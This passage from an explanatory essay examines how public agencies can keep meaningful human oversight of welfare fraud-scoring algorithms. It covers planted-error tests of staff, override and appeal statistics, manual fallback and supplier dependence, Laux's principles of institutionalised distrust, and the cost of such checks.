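The pilot succeeded because it exposed the algorithm's failure and led Amsterdam to stop a system that had taken years of careful design. Other authorities did much less. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam's experience shows that tests before launch may miss problems that appear with real applicants, though one city's experience can't show that every fraud score will fail.

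### Checks after launch

Staff may be more careful during a trial than a year later. The agency can keep testing them by planting known errors among their ordinary cases and recording how many they catch. Airport security does this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A benefits agency would have to remove each planted error before it affected a claimant.

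Planted errors are most useful when a system is accurate. If 85% of a fraud score's flags are wrong, staff see plenty of real errors, and the agency can measure how many they catch by reinvestigating a random sample. But if a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an official who handles 20 cases a day might see four or five errors in a year, too few to measure how often the official catches them. Two planted errors a week would add about 100 a year. They could also keep the official more alert, since people check more after seeing a system fail. For the same reason, the test might make oversight look better than it would be without them.

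The agency could also publish how often staff override the system. As with the Polish job centres and the Catalan prisons, this figure means little by itself, but comparing it with the system's error rate can show that staff are failing to catch its mistakes. In the fraud example, 85% of flags are wrong. If staff reject only 10% of flags, they uphold at least 88% of the false ones, even if every flag they reject is false. Anyone could calculate this from the two published figures without seeing the case files.

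Appeal figures need similar care. Suppose that one in ten of the 4,455 wrongly accused people appeals and 80% of those appeals succeed. The same results would look excellent if the agency reported that appeals overturned only 0.4% of its decisions on 100,000 claims, and terrible if it reported that it lost 80% of the appeals by honest people. The agency should publish the numbers of accusations, appeals and successful appeals, and it should investigate some accusations that nobody appealed.

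### Keeping the means to switch the system off

Strauß's rule that a system must stop during a legal review is credible only if staff can do the work without it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people who oversee AI lose skills they no longer practise, as Bainbridge argued about people who oversee automated plants. The US Navy offers one example of how to keep such skills. According to CSET, the crews of its Aegis air-defence system can identify aircraft manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. The *Vincennes* disaster showed that people who can do a task manually may still do it badly under stress.

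A benefits agency could send a random 5% of claims to officials without the AI system's score. It would lose any time the system saves on those claims, but its staff would stay in practice. It would also learn how well they decide without the system, and it would gain records that the system hadn't influenced, which would make a feedback loop easier to detect.

The agency must also be able to leave its supplier. In his 2024 report, Strauß warns that most organisations depend on a few large software companies and have little say in how the products work. He recommends considering open-source systems. He also describes a "creeping" introduction of AI, in which suppliers add AI functions to operating systems and office programs that an organisation already uses. The agency's procedure should therefore cover updates as well as purchases, or it will miss these additions.

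A second supplier offers some protection, but different companies' models often make the same mistakes. Before paying for two systems, the agency could run both on the same past claims and count the errors they share.

### Institutionalised distrust

All these measures depend on someone carrying them out honestly. Johann Laux's answer, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Laux derives six principles for the oversight of AI, mainly in the public sector:

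- *Justification*: the agency shows that its overseers are competent, and tests them to find out.
- *Periodical mandates*: auditors rotate, so that they don't go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again.
- *Collective decisions*: several people decide together, so that one person's bad motives or mistakes matter less.
- *Limited competence*: no oversight body has all the power, and bodies with similar expertise check one another.
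- *Justiciability and accountability*: people can appeal or go to court.
- *Transparency*: the agency publishes how its oversight works and how overseers performed in tests.

Laux separates overseers who help make a decision, such as caseworkers, from those who correct it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal bodies. Rotation and limits on power apply only to the second group. Some such appeal bodies already exist. Meta, which owns Facebook, has an Oversight Board that hears appeals about content. In 2022 the board restored a post that the company's partly automated system had removed. The case shows that such a body can correct a mistake, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the body misses.

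The principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on every two years is harder to capture but has less time to learn how a system works. Groups can also amplify their members' errors. Laux thinks two people are usually too few to gain much from combining their judgments, and suggests adding a third if the aim is better decisions. But a third person may not help if all three see the same score before they read the file. The flight crews in the follow-up to Skitka's experiments suggest this is a real risk.

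Laux expects, based on democratic theory, that the principles will improve overseers' incentives more than their competence, but acknowledges that the effects will vary from one system to another.

### Is the extra work worthwhile?

An agency might object that these checks cost too much. Strauß warns that AI creates more work at first, including data maintenance and quality control. In the fraud example, spending an extra hour on each flagged file would take 5,850 hours a year, or about four full-time officials. If each official costs €60,000 a year, and the extra hour reduces the share of false flags they uphold from 90% to 20%, the agency pays about €70 for each wrong accusation it avoids. Most people would consider that cheap, but the agency may not, because the claimant bears most of the harm. This is a reason to make the checks a condition of using the system, and to include their cost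 when the agency compares it with other options.

Delay is a stronger objection when a system helps people. If a tool finds households that qualify for tax relief, each month of review may leave some of them without money they are entitled to. An agency could reasonably start using such a tool on a small scale and review it during use. Delaying a fraud score, however, protects people from false accusations. For such a score, the Federation's limit of two years before the first review is too long, since staff who uphold 90% of false flags would accuse 8,910 honest people in that time. The agency could detect the problem within weeks by reinvestigating a sample.

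There is already evidence of box-ticking. A California law requires a yearly inventory of all high-risk automated decision systems in state use. The Federation reports that the state's technology department listed none, despite publicly known examples that looked worrying. Strauß's review has the same weakness, because people can simply answer yes to his questions. The review would be harder to evade if the agency had to publish figures, such as the share of false flags that staff uphold, and if it decided in advance what result would make it stop using the system. Srinivasan and Laird suggest such "no-go" criteria. Agencies could still manipulate the figures, so someone independent would have to choose the sample.

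Strict rules may also deprive people of a good system. Rejecting a fraud score doesn't remove bias, because officials still have to decide whom to investigate. In the Dutch childcare scandal, officials presumed without help from software that most parents in a group were at fault. The agency should therefore compare the system with what its staff do now. This argument supports using the score to select files, but not letting staff treat a flag as proof.

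The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has shown Strauß's review reduces errors. He called it a draft in 2021 and reported no trial of it. Its questions are sensible, and at one level or another they would have raised doubts about several systems that are known to have failed, but it is easy to find the right question once a failure is public. Reviewers might also miss most new faults, or become over-confident in a system that has passed.

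An agency with many offices could test the review by introducing it first in half of them, chosen at random, and reinvestigating the same number of accusations in each half. If the offices with the review accused just as many honest people as the others, the agency could drop it and spend the money on giving caseworkers more time per file.
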